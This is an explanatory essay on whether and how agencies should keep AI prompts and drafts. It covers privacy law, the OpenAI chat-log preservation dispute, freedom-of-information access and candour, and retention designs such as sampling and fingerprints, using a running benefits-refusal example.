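The Court of Justice ruled on the last of these duties in February 2025, in a case about the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for about €10 a month because an automated assessment found the customer not creditworthy enough. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the explanation might reveal trade secrets, a court or data-protection authority had to see the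 information and decide how much of it the customer could see.

The ruling does not require anyone to keep drafts, but an agency that kept neither the prompt nor the output would find it hard to explain how its tool used a claimant's income.

The right to this explanation covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but an officer signed the benefits letter. In an earlier case, decided in 2023, about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The claimant could argue that an officer who changed 12 of 400 words drew strongly on the tool. The agency could reply that the officer had considered the file and made the decision before asking for a letter. The prompts and drafts would be among the best evidence for either side.

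### A stated purpose and an end date

An agency can comply with both privacy and record-keeping rules if it decides in advance what the drafts are for. It could, for example, keep the prompts and the last AI draft behind each refusal for two years, to decide appeals and to check how well its officers review AI text. It needs these records for both purposes. Keeping drafts because they might be useful one day is too vague a purpose, since it would justify keeping every draft forever.

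In the benefits case, the claimant can still appeal in month fourteen, so if drafts were kept for less than two years, they could be deleted before the appeal. Two years would be hard to justify by appeals alone if most arrived within three months and the law barred them after six.

The agency can also keep less data. To show what the tool received, it could save a link to the version of a medical report that the officer used instead of a second copy, as long as it also preserved that version.

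If a claimant asked in month six for the drafts to be deleted, the agency could lawfully refuse because it might need them to defend its decision. Under Article 18, if the agency no longer needs the drafts but the claimant needs them for a legal claim, the claimant can require the agency to keep them and stop using them for most other purposes. To do this, the claimant has to know the drafts exist and ask before the agency deletes them.

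The US Privacy Act of 1974 similarly allows federal agencies to keep only information about a person that is relevant and necessary to their legal purposes. The Act mainly protects records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or identifying number. If an agency filed its drafts by claimant, the claimant would therefore probably have a right to see and correct them, subject to exemptions. Drafts kept in a general chat log might fall outside the Act.

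### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

A court can override a privacy policy's promise to delete data. The *New York Times* and other news publishers, which were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York, wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence of how often the model reproduced their articles. In January 2025 they asked Judge Wang, who also handled the dispute over the newspaper's own AI logs, to make OpenAI preserve its output. She refused a blanket order but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. In response, OpenAI cited its users' wishes and "numerous privacy laws and regulations".

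By May, OpenAI had still not told the court whether it would preserve those chats. Judge Wang's *Order* (2025) directed the company to preserve all output it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required the deletion.

The order applied to the free version of ChatGPT and most paid ones, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). OpenAI normally destroys a deleted chat within 30 days, but the order required it to keep these chats indefinitely. It stored them separately, where only a small legal and security team could open them. The order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

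OpenAI appealed to Judge Stein, who let the order stand in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Some may, but people also delete chats about their health or their marriage, and the order covered those too.

The two sides then agreed to end the ongoing duty from September 26, 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The agreement gives no reason for the exception, but all of these places have the GDPR or similar laws. OpenAI also had to keep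 preserving chats from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named, wherever the users were.

The publishers also wanted to read older conversations. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion and later asked for 120 million, before accepting OpenAI's offer of 20 million chats dated December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI would first remove names, passwords and other identifying details. In October 2025, it proposed instead to search the sample and hand over only the chats related to the publishers' work, but Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million.

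In its objection to Stein, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that the publishers themselves had estimated that only 0.001 to 0.006 percent of the 20 million chats, or 200 to 1,200, were likely to be relevant. The rest could include letters to partners, questions about immigration status and journalists' investigations. The publishers, filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2025), called the privacy concern "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence.

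Stein upheld Wang's decision on January 5, 2026. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), he found that she had adequately protected users through the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting how the parties could use the chats. He accepted that chats without any of the publishers' text could still matter, because they might support OpenAI's fair use defence. OpenAI had relied on a case in which an appeals court limited disclosure of wiretapped phone calls. Stein found that case different, partly because ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

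That last argument is weaker for people the users wrote about. The benefits claimant gave their details to a government agency, perhaps because they had no other way to get the money, and did not choose to share them with an AI company.

OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025, after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per chat. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on January 22. In March she ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

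In July 2026, News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They allege it deleted billions of chats after the lawsuit began and continued to do so after the May 2025 order. They say it had to replace more than a million chats in the sample because it had not kept the originals. They also accuse it of telling the court that it could not search its logs for their articles when it already had tools to do so. The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the full logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying.

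OpenAI replied in August that the publishers' sanctions motion sought to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). As of early December 2026, the court does not seem to have ruled on the motion. If the publishers are right, the May order took away users' control over their deleted chats without securing a complete record for the court.

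Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, criticized OpenAI's position in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, arguing that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data. That is a little unfair, since many users want their old chats saved. But deleting a chat before anyone has a duty to keep it protects privacy better than any promise to keep it confidential.

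### Removing names from drafts

Removing names makes a draft safer but may not make it anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names. Two *New York Times* reporters identified one user from her searches, and OpenAI cited their work in a dispute with the newspaper in 2025. The reporters did not need special software, but one identification does not show that most of the 650,000 users were identifiable.

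More recent research also suggests that removing identifiers is not enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite several studies in which attackers could recover sensitive information from data that someone had tried to protect. One, *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin and colleagues, 2025), tested a commercial Microsoft tool for removing personal identifiers and found that it failed to protect 74 percent of the information in a set of medical texts.

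Ordinary facts can identify someone when combined. Suppose the agency has 100,000 claimants, and a draft omits the claimant's name but mentions an occupation shared by one claimant in 100, an illness shared by one in 50 and a town where one in 40 lives. If the three facts are unrelated, the expected number of claimants who match all of them by chance is 100,000 ÷ (100 × 50 × 40), or 0.5. A neighbour who knew these facts about the claimant could be fairly confident who the draft was about.

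The agency could remove those facts as well, but an auditor may need them. The auditor has to see both numbers to discover that the tool turned $2,090 into $2,900, but an exact income can help identify someone. OpenAI's 19 billion redactions are an extreme case of the same problem.

For audits, pseudonyms often work better than heavy redaction. The agency could replace the claimant's name with a code in both the draft and the relevant part of the file, and store the list of codes separately. The auditor could then compare the incomes without learning whose they were, and the agency could still find the claimant if the letter was wrong. Because the agency could reverse the process, the drafts would remain personal data for it under the GDPR, and the end date would still apply.

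### Encryption, access limits and breaches

Encryption protects drafts from a thief who copies the files without the key, but not from one who steals the password of someone allowed to read them. OpenAI said in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) that it was developing encryption on users' devices that would stop even OpenAI from reading their messages. An agency could not use such a system in quite the same way, because an officer who held the only key could block an audit by losing it. The records office would need a key too. If it used a separate key for each claim, it could destroy that key to make every copy of the claim's drafts unreadable, including backups.

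Access limits matter just as much, because many misuses of personal data involve people who were allowed into the system. The agency could let appeals staff open only the drafts for the claim they are handling, and log each time they open one. Such limits can weaken over time. OpenAI says that after Wang ordered it to give the 20 million chats to the news publishers, other plaintiffs in the litigation also demanded to inspect them. Users may also misunderstand who has access. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action, filed in September 2026, in which two users allege that workers at outside companies review ChatGPT conversations without users' consent.

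A breach can expose a whole store of records at once. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million unencrypted log entries, including chat histories.

The damage from a theft depends on how much the organisation keeps as well as for how long, so keeping everything for a short time can expose more people than keeping a few important records for years. The benefits agency's 10,000 staff produce about 50 million exchanges a year, at the rate assumed earlier for estimating storage costs. If the agency kept everything for 30 days, a thief could take about 4 million exchanges, and if it kept everything for seven years, 350 million. If it refused 100,000 claims a year, kept the three exchanges behind each refusal for two years and deleted everything else immediately,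 it would hold 600,000 exchanges, about a seventh as many as under the 30-day rule.

The agency already holds most of the claimant's personal data in the case file, so a breach of the drafts would not always reveal much more. The added risk is greatest if the drafts are stored in a separate system with weaker security, or contain guesses and false statements that the file does not. Storing the drafts with the case file would avoid a second target, although a single breach could then expose both.

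### What prompts can tell an employer

The officer also has reasons to worry about retention. With timestamps, a manager could see when the officer started work, how long they spent on each draft and which rules they had to ask about. A prompt might also contain something the officer would never put in a letter, such as a request to fix their spelling because they are dyslexic. An agency that saved prompts to help claimants could easily end up with a detailed record of its staff.

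Arnold Lee, a lawyer at Spencer Fane, advises companies to tell employees plainly that their AI chats are not private and may become evidence. He also warns against keeping every prompt indefinitely, because a hasty prompt can look very different to a jury. Employers need to warn staff, but a warning does not make every use of their prompts fair. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a man whose employer had dismissed him after reading his messages. It found that the Romanian courts had not established whether the employer had told him in advance about the extent of the monitoring, or properly considered whether less intrusive methods would have worked.

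An agency could tell its officers that it keeps prompts for appeals and audits, and forbid managers to use them for routine performance rankings. A total ban on using prompts against staff would go too far, because an officer who signs 50 wrong letters is a danger to claimants. The agency could require a specific reason, such as an audit that found repeated missed errors, before anyone reviewed one officer's prompts across many cases.

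### Whose interests should decide

The claimant and the officer would often want different things:

| Material | The claimant | The officer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt showing where the wrong income came from | Wants it kept until the appeal and any lawsuit are over | Wants it kept if the tool made the mistake, and perhaps deleted if the officer typed $2,900 |
| Medical reports pasted into a prompt | Wants the extra copy deleted, unless the reports affected the decision | May want it deleted too, if pasting them broke a rule |
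| Discarded guess about an undeclared partner | May want it deleted as an insult, or kept as evidence of bias | Probably wants it deleted |
| Prompts unrelated to any claim | Has no interest in them | Wants them deleted quickly |

Neither the officer nor the claimant should control the drafts alone. If the officer could delete the chat after signing the letter, the claimant could lose evidence they would want in month fourteen. Letting the claimant insist on erasing it could also deprive other people with the same error in their letters of useful evidence.

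The agency has to decide which of an officer's prompts and drafts to keep. It can justify keeping the prompts and the last draft used to write a refusal, even if the officer would prefer to delete them. It has no comparable reason to keep the officer's unrelated prompts, and deleting those early protects the officer's privacy without harming the claimant.

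## Public access to drafts and its effect on candour

An agency that keeps prompts and drafts for appeals may also have to show them to journalists. Freedom-of-information laws let anyone ask a public body for information it holds, and they generally cover drafts, whether or not the body was required to keep them. The candour objection to keeping these records is that officials may become more guarded if they know strangers may read their prompts.

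### When the public can ask for a draft

In May 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the UK's Freedom of Information Act, addressed AI drafts in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*. According to the ICO, when staff at a public authority use AI for work, the Act covers both their prompts and the text the AI generates. If the tool keeps past conversations and a request covers them, the authority has to search the tool. The authority can't withhold AI text merely because it's wrong, though it should explain any doubts about accuracy to the person asking.

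The ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI generated FOI requests* (2026) is mostly about requests written with AI, rather than access to AI drafts. Officials told the regulator that using AI makes requests longer and broader. AI may therefore be increasing both the number of drafts and the number of requests that could cover them.

Washington State's law has a similar reach. MRSC's *Open the Pod Bay Doors* concludes that saved prompts are most likely public records, based on *Belenski v. Jefferson County*, a 2015 case in which a state appeals court held that automatic logs of county employees' internet use were public records. If a prompt still exists on the day a request arrives, the agency must produce it, even if its retention period has ended. An agency that plans to delete its chats after 30 days but forgets may have to release them years later.

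Choi (2026), in *Public Records Act Meets AI*, reports that someone has asked a Californian city for its "generative AI records". Choi expects the state's broad definition of a public record to cover AI content used in agency business.

These laws apply only to records that exist. The UK Act makes it a crime to destroy a record to prevent its release after someone has requested it, but that offence does not cover switching off chat history before anyone asks. An authority that dislikes disclosure can therefore avoid most of it by choosing a tool that saves nothing.

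### The exemption for internal deliberation

Agencies that keep drafts do not always have to release them. Exemption 5 of the US Freedom of Information Act lets federal agencies withhold internal documents that they could also withhold from an opponent in a lawsuit. It includes the deliberative process privilege, which protects material that is both predecisional (produced before the agency decided) and deliberative (part of working out what to decide). The privilege is meant to let officials give frank advice.

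The US Supreme Court applied the deliberative process privilege to drafts in *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021). Two agencies had drafted opinions on how a proposed rule for power-plant cooling systems would affect endangered species, but never issued them because the rule changed. The Court held that the agencies could withhold the drafts even though they contained the last views staff had expressed on the earlier version of the rule.

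The privilege generally doesn't let an agency withhold facts that it can separate from the advice, and an agency can lose the protection if it formally adopts a draft's reasoning as its own. Since 2016, an agency has also had to foresee some harm from releasing a document before withholding it, and it can no longer use the privilege for documents at least 25 years old.

In the benefits case, all three drafts are predecisional. But the $2,900 figure is factual, so the agency might have to release it even if it could withhold the surrounding text. To withhold that text, the agency would also need to explain how releasing a draft of a routine letter would make its officers less frank in future.

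Courts do not seem to have settled how the privilege applies to AI text. Its purpose applies more to prompts than to outputs, because an officer may write prompts less freely if others will read them, while the prospect of disclosure does not inhibit a language model. An output can still reveal what the officer asked, so an agency could reasonably argue for withholding both in a sensitive policy matter.

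The UK Act has comparable exemptions for policy-making and for the free and frank exchange of views, but the authority usually has to weigh them against the public interest in disclosure. Washington State exempts opinions and recommendations in preliminary drafts, but generally only until the agency acts on them.

### The technology secretary's ChatGPT questions

In January 2025, someone asked Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for the full ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. DSIT refused because Kyle's account mixed personal and official chats, and separating them in the requested data file would have exceeded the legal cost limit of £600, or 24 hours of work (*Response*, 2025). The department suggested asking instead for a plain-text copy of his official chats.

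A request in exactly those words followed the same day, and DSIT released the chats four weeks later. *New Scientist* obtained them, The Independent reported. Kyle had asked seven questions: which podcasts he should appear on, which of them had the most listeners, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, what "digital inclusion" meant (twice), and how to explain antimatter and quantum physics simply.

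The release showed that a minister had asked a chatbot a question from his own policy area and received a generic list of ten reasons, but not whether he used the answer. The published text has no dates and no link to any speech or policy paper, so a reader can't compare it with what the government later said. It is therefore much less useful for overseeing decisions than the benefits officer's prompts would be if the agency had filed them with the letter.

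Later requests produced less. When someone asked for the official AI prompts of four other ministers, DSIT confirmed that it held them but called the request "vexatious", a legal term that can cover requests that are too burdensome. Its reasons did not fit the request. DSIT said its searches had returned material unrelated to Kyle's ChatGPT history, although the request was about other people, and it suggested asking for emails with a particular subject line. DSIT used the same wording that day to refuse a request for its internal messages about the *New Scientist* story, so it may have copied the explanation from one refusal to the other.

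DSIT also refused a request for the AI chats of all government ministers because the search would have exceeded the cost limit. In answer to another request, it said it held no ChatGPT conversations that ministers had conducted through government email accounts between December 2024 and mid-March 2025. An outsider can't tell whether ministers had no such conversations or the department didn't keep them.

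### What two Washington cities' chat logs showed

A much larger release came from Washington State, where the news organisations Cascade PBS and KNKX asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT logs. Everett and Bellingham responded fastest and most fully, releasing thousands of pages. In *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, Sanford (2025) compared some of these logs with the documents the cities had sent out or published, and continued the comparison in *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up*.

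| What the city sent or published | What the logs added |
|---|---|
| A reply to a resident who had complained about unploughed snow | ChatGPT wrote it, and staff added four words |
| A mayor's letter urging a congressman to back a bill on police drones | ChatGPT wrote the whole letter from a three-sentence prompt |
| 23 letters of support from officials and organisations, in an application for $7 million of federal housing money | Almost all were identical to letters ChatGPT had generated for a city employee |
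| Updates to Everett's long-term development plan, with no apparent factual errors | ChatGPT repeatedly got housing figures wrong, and an employee noticed |

None of the material Sanford reviewed disclosed the use of AI, although state guidance called for labels. The resident who had complained about the snow said she felt "totally dismissed" after seeing the log. Her reaction is understandable, but the log does not prove that nobody read her email. The employee supplied the substance of the reply by telling ChatGPT to acknowledge her concerns and mention that crews had been out ploughing.

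The logs also contained evidence in the cities' favour that the final documents could not have provided. ChatGPT had invented passenger figures for Bellingham's airport and cited a state law that does not exist. In another case, it said 29 public comments expressed worry about rapid development, and an employee who had read them replied that they mostly supported more housing. Sanford found that staff had corrected most of the errors, which suggests they were reviewing the drafts.

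Much of what the cities released had little to do with oversight. Employees had asked for help declining a birthday invitation, applying for other jobs and telling a colleague that their work was poor. One asked for arguments against a political opponent of their boss, which the public has more reason to know about. Records officers redacted some confidential material, including computer code for tracking homeless encampments and details of an open police case, but many unredacted chats contained sensitive personal information.

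The release included no chats from elected officials. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, told Sanford she had used ChatGPT and Claude for work without logging in, so her chats had not been saved. She considered the work transitory and said she now makes sure to log in.

### Why officials might need private drafts

People often find out what they think by trying out ideas they later reject. If they expect others to read those attempts, they may stop making them. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, made this argument to Congress in 1993, when legislators wanted the Fed to publish transcripts of its meetings on interest rates. He warned that participants could not work well if they feared publication of their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions". Meade and Stasavage point out that James Madison had said much the same about the secret convention that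 wrote the US Constitution.

The objection may be even stronger for prompts than for meetings or memos. Officials write memos for colleagues, but they can ask a chatbot questions they would be embarrassed to ask a colleague. A minister who expected headlines might not ask what antimatter is and then explain it badly in public. A benefits officer who was unsure of a rule might guess instead of asking. An official might also avoid asking for the best case against the government's policy, because the prompt could look disloyal out of context.

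Other staff might keep asking the AI, but on a personal phone. The agency would then have no log, and a claimant's details might go to an AI company under consumer terms the agency had never approved. In the worst case, a rule meant to improve oversight would lead to poorer decisions and leave auditors with bland, misleading prompts.

Politicians have made similar complaints about freedom of information generally. Tony Blair, whose government introduced the UK Act, later called himself an "idiot" for doing so, partly because he thought it discouraged frank discussion. Savage (2025) recalled this in *The net widens* when reporting that the release of Kyle's chats had frustrated ministers.

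### What happened at the Federal Reserve

The best evidence on candour comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, the Federal Reserve's rate-setting body. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, most of them learned that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended this to future meetings. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought no outsider would read it with what they said once they expected publication.

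Meade (2005) read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposed interest rate. Members disagreed aloud in about 15 percent of 1,205 cases, far more often than they voted against him. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used similar data to compare the meetings before and after the discovery. After 1993, members were less likely to disagree with Greenspan aloud, after allowing for the state of the economy and the Federal Reserve's own inflation forecasts. Their formal votes did not change in the same way, which fits the candour explanation because the votes had always been public.

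Comparing before and after can mislead because other things also changed in the 1990s. For example, President Clinton appointed more academic economists to the Federal Reserve's board. Hansen, McMahon and Prat therefore also compared newer members with experienced ones in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). Newcomers still have a reputation to make and should react more strongly to publicity, whereas a change in the economy should affect all members. The researchers used software to count each member's words, questions and numbers, and to sort their remarks by topic.

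They examined two parts of each meeting separately. Members first gave their views of the economy, which they had usually prepared, and then discussed Greenspan's proposal for interest rates. The table shows the changes in this second, less scripted discussion, as a percentage of the average before publication.

| Per member, per meeting | Average change for all members | Extra change for newcomers, compared with members who had 20 more years' experience |
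|---|---|---|
| Words | +30% | No clear difference |
| Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers mentioned | +45% | +78% |

Members gave longer speeches and had less back-and-forth, with newcomers withdrawing from it most. Newcomers also showed what Hansen and colleagues call conformity. They kept to a narrower range of topics and, on a measure estimated from those topics, became slightly less likely than veterans to dissent.

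But Hansen and colleagues also found an effect they call discipline, in which people prepare better when others will judge their work. In the first part of the meeting, newcomers cited more numbers and raised a wider range of topics than before, relative to veterans. The newcomers' remarks also had more influence on what colleagues, particularly Greenspan, later discussed. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit from discipline was at least as important as the harm from conformity.

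That conclusion is less secure than the finding that the meetings changed. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in 1990, newcomers' use of numbers in the first part rose by about as much as it had after the real change, though not by a statistically significant amount. The Federal Reserve also began lightly editing its transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short interjections and so exaggerated the average fall in statements. When Hansen and colleagues applied their newcomer comparison to Meade and Stasavage's own measure of dissent, the result was in the same direction but not significant. Neither study establishes whether interest-rate decisions got better or worse.

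### Record-keeping under Britain's Freedom of Information Act

British researchers have looked for the same effect across government, mainly through interviews. Robert Hazell of University College London told an official commission that his unit had interviewed about 120 people and looked for three effects: less thorough advice from officials, less frank discussion among ministers and poorer written records (*Note of meeting between Lord Burns and Professor Hazell, Constitution Unit, UCL*, 2015).

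Ministers strongly believed that the Act had made people more guarded. Officials were less convinced, because they knew that a request for any particular piece of advice was unlikely. Hazell found no strong evidence that the Act had directly caused this. Records had got worse in places, but tighter budgets and the move to electronic files could also explain that.

Other accounts mostly agree. The *Note of mtg between Lord Burns and Dr Ben Worthy* records that Worthy, another researcher, told the same commission he had found no conclusive evidence of an effect on candour and that officials also feared leaks. Civil Service World's *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20* describes research finding that the Act had, if anything, made civil servants take record-keeping more seriously. Democratic Audit's *The Governments Freedom of Information commission tilts the political discussion towards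 damage* notes that a parliamentary committee could not conclude "with any certainty" that the Act had made officials less candid.

Kingsley Napley (2012), a law firm, reports that Hazell's unit found no harm to the quality of advice, but did find that written records were sometimes less full and frank than the advice itself. This gives the objection some support, and it matters for AI drafts because an auditor has only the written record. Interviews are a weak way to detect the problem, since an official who had stopped writing things down to avoid disclosure might not admit it to a researcher.

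### How far the evidence applies to prompts

No published study seems to have measured yet how officials' use of AI changes when they learn that their employer keeps their prompts. An agency could run one fairly easily. It could save everyone's prompts but tell only half of its officers, chosen at random, that auditors would read a sample, and then compare how many questions each group asked and how many of each group's errors reached claimants. It would also have to find out whether officers had switched to personal accounts, because prompts sent from those accounts would be missing from its figures. Not telling the other half about the audit would raise a problem of fairness to staff.

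Until someone does this, the Federal Reserve offers the closest comparison, but it differs from prompting in two important ways. A committee member has to disagree in front of colleagues and a powerful chairman, while an officer typing to a chatbot has nobody in the room to agree with, so the pressure to conform should be weaker. Members also knew that the Federal Reserve would publish everything they said under their own names, whereas most prompts will never interest a journalist.

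But publication can come much sooner. Committee members had five years before anyone outside read their words, while Kyle's chats were public four weeks after the successful request. A minister may still be defending the policy when the chats are released.

The comparison may be most useful if the two halves of the committee's meetings are considered separately. Exploratory prompts resemble the unscripted discussion, where members asked fewer questions once they expected publication. A nearly finished draft is more like the prepared remarks, where publicity seems to have encouraged better preparation. If AI drafts follow the same pattern, knowing that someone might check the third draft could lead the benefits officer to compare its income figure with the file, with little loss of useful exploration. Saving every early question would be more likely to discourage that exploration.

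Candour also matters less in some jobs than in others. A policy adviser may need to consider ideas that would look terrible in a newspaper, but a benefits officer applies rules to a file and should be able to explain each step to the claimant. If keeping drafts discourages the officer from telling the AI to finish a case because there is no time to check it, the agency loses nothing of value, provided the officer then checks the work.

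The Washington logs suggest that a legal right of access does not by itself make people guarded. State guidance had treated AI exchanges as public records since 2024, yet employees argued with ChatGPT and asked it about their careers. One told it they were struggling to persuade their city to fund climate action. Employees may not have known about the guidance, or may have thought nobody would request the records. The news reports could change that, so officials' behaviour before 2025 is a poor guide to how frank they will be now.

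### Whether delay or restricted access would help

Delaying publication does not remove its effect on candour. The Federal Reserve's transcripts stay private for five years, and its members still changed how they spoke. They might have changed even more under immediate publication, but neither study can test that. In 2015, the Bank of England decided to publish transcripts of the second day of its rate-setting meetings after eight years, but not those of the first day. Hansen and colleagues favour this arrangement because members do most of their thinking before the second day and use that day to explain their positions.

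A long delay would also defeat the purpose of keeping the benefits drafts, because the claimant needs them at month fourteen and the money may matter much less in five years. Letting appeals staff and auditors read the drafts immediately, while keeping them from the public, would answer more of the objection and harm the claimant less. Journalists could study anonymised audit results instead of individual chats.

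But an agency can't fully guarantee such an arrangement, because freedom-of-information law may override its internal access rules. Privacy exemptions would normally stop a stranger from obtaining a named claimant's drafts, but they would give less protection to an official's questions about policy. An agency that promised its staff complete secrecy could have to break that promise when the first request arrived. It would do better to tell them which exemptions are likely to apply, and to give them a separate place for personal chats so that a request for official chats doesn't also retrieve personal ones.

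Officers who fear their manager more than the press might care more about a ban on using their prompts for routine performance rankings than about whether the public can read their drafts.

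## Ways to keep some drafts and not others

An agency can keep only some drafts by limiting how long it keeps them, which versions it keeps, or which decisions it keeps them for. Each limit removes a different kind of evidence, so the choice depends on what the agency expects to use the drafts for.

### Five designs

The simplest design is to save every prompt and output and delete it after, say, 90 days. Nobody has to judge which drafts matter, and for 90 days the agency can reconstruct any decision in full, including the drafts its officers rejected. After that the saved prompts and outputs are gone, so someone has to notice a problem and stop the deletion in time. That could work when an AI agent emails a file to a stranger, but not when nobody questions a wrong income for 14 months. At the rate assumed earlier, the benefits agency would also be holding about 12 million exchanges at any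 moment, few of which would ever matter.

California's police law instead requires the agency to keep the first AI draft for as long as the final text. Software can save both automatically if an administrator has switched the feature on, as with Draft One's retention setting. The agency loses the prompts and everything between the two versions, so the record can mislead if the officer generated several drafts. Saving the prompts and the last AI draft as well would fix this.

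Alternatively, the agency could keep all the versions and prompts, but only for high-stakes decisions, which is roughly how Australia's "major drafts" test works. Officers can't reliably choose case by case, because they don't know which errors they have missed. The agency should instead define the category in advance by something software can read, such as the code for a refusal. But a category such as refusals can still leave out cases that matter. If the tool had written $1,290 instead of $2,090, the officer might have approved too large a benefit, and the agency might have demanded the money back two years later. That approval could have hurt the claimant as much as a refusal, but the agency would not have kept its drafts.

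A random sample avoids this problem, because software picks the decisions. The agency might keep all the prompts and drafts behind 5 percent of its decisions. The software should pick after the officer has signed, so that nobody takes extra care over the sampled cases. The agency would therefore have to hold all the prompts and drafts until then. If it refused 100,000 claims a year, it would keep the drafts behind 5,000 refusals. Suppose 4 percent of the drafts contained an error and officers caught three-quarters of those errors. The sample would contain about 200 draft errors, enough to place the catch rate between about 69 and 80 percent. That is a much narrower range than the earlier audit of 300 decisions could give. But auditors would have to check all 5,000 drafts against their files, so their time would limit the sample long before storage did.

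Sampling is also a good way to detect that a fault exists. If an update to the tool caused 50 wrong refusals, a 5 percent sample would have about an 8 percent chance of missing all of them (0.95⁵⁰). But on average the sample would include only two or three of the 50, and the agency would have to find the others from the letters and files. Sampling is almost useless for one claimant with one appeal, because there is a 95 percent chance that the agency has deleted their drafts.

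The design that needs the least storage keeps only a fingerprint of each draft, not the text. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that a cryptographic hash function computes from a text of any length. One common function, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. Changing $2,900 to $2,090 in a draft would give a completely different fingerprint, and cryptographers designed the function so that nobody could feasibly find two texts with the same one. Fingerprints for all 50 million of the agency's yearly exchanges would take up about 1.6 gigabytes.

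If a copy of the third draft later turned up in the officer's chat history, the agency could compute its fingerprint and compare it with the stored one. A match would show that nobody had altered the text since the agency made the fingerprint. If every copy were lost, the agency could not recover the text from the fingerprint, so someone still has to keep the draft.

A fingerprint can also reveal private information. Someone who knew every word of a draft except the income could compute the fingerprint for each whole-dollar figure up to $10,000 and see which one matched. The agency can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the calculation.

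### How long to keep the drafts

If an agency deletes its drafts after a fixed period, and stops the deletion whenever someone reports a problem, the drafts will survive only for problems that people discover within that period. For example, if people discover 40 percent of wrong refusals within a year, keeping drafts for a year will preserve them for only that 40 percent.

Suppose that half of all problems are found within 12 months, and that a problem not yet found has the same chance of being found each month, however old it is. The delays then follow an exponential distribution, and the share of problems found within *t* months is 1 − 2^(−*t*/12). About 16 percent are found within three months, and the share still undiscovered halves every year.

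Fraud examiners have measured how long workplace fraud goes undetected, but no comparable figures seem to exist for errors in AI drafts. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection.

| Drafts kept for | Problems discovered by then, in the illustration | Workplace frauds detected by then |
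|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16% | Not reported |
| 6 months | 29% | 33% |
| 12 months | 50% | 56% |
| 24 months | 75% | 78% |
| 36 months | 88% | 87% |
| 60 months | 97% | 95% |

The two columns are very close, but a benefits agency shouldn't simply adopt the fraud figures. Most fraudsters hide what they are doing, which delays discovery, whereas nobody is hiding the income in the claimant's letter. But a fraud usually continues for months and gives colleagues many chances to notice it, while a wrong letter may go out once and never be read carefully again. The agency would do better to record how long it takes to find its own errors. Even then it would underestimate the delay at first, because the slowest errors would not yet have been found.

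An agency can also find problems sooner instead of keeping drafts longer. ACFE found that organisations uncovered frauds up to four times faster with active methods, such as management review and monitoring, than when they waited for an accident or a confession. Some of that difference may be because reviews catch the easier frauds. But if regular audits cut the agency's median time to find a problem from 12 months to three, keeping drafts for one year would cover 94 percent of problems instead of 50 percent.

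For appeals, legal deadlines are a better guide than averages. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) can reopen a benefits decision for any reason within 12 months of the first notice. After that it needs good cause, and SSA's *Reopening for Good Cause* (2017) gives it up to two years from the notice for Supplemental Security Income, which depends on the claimant's income, and up to four years for benefits based on work record. SSA's *Conditions for reopening* (1980) sets no time limit for reopening a Supplemental Security Income decision obtained by fraud or similar fault.

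If the benefits agency followed the rules for Supplemental Security Income, a claimant who first complained in month fourteen would have missed the 12-month period and would have to show good cause to have the refusal reopened. The mismatch between the letter and the file would probably be enough. Keeping the drafts for two years would cover nearly every refusal that the agency could still reopen, apart from those involving fraud. The agency could also cite the rule that the two-year figure comes from if anyone asked why it was holding personal data for so long.

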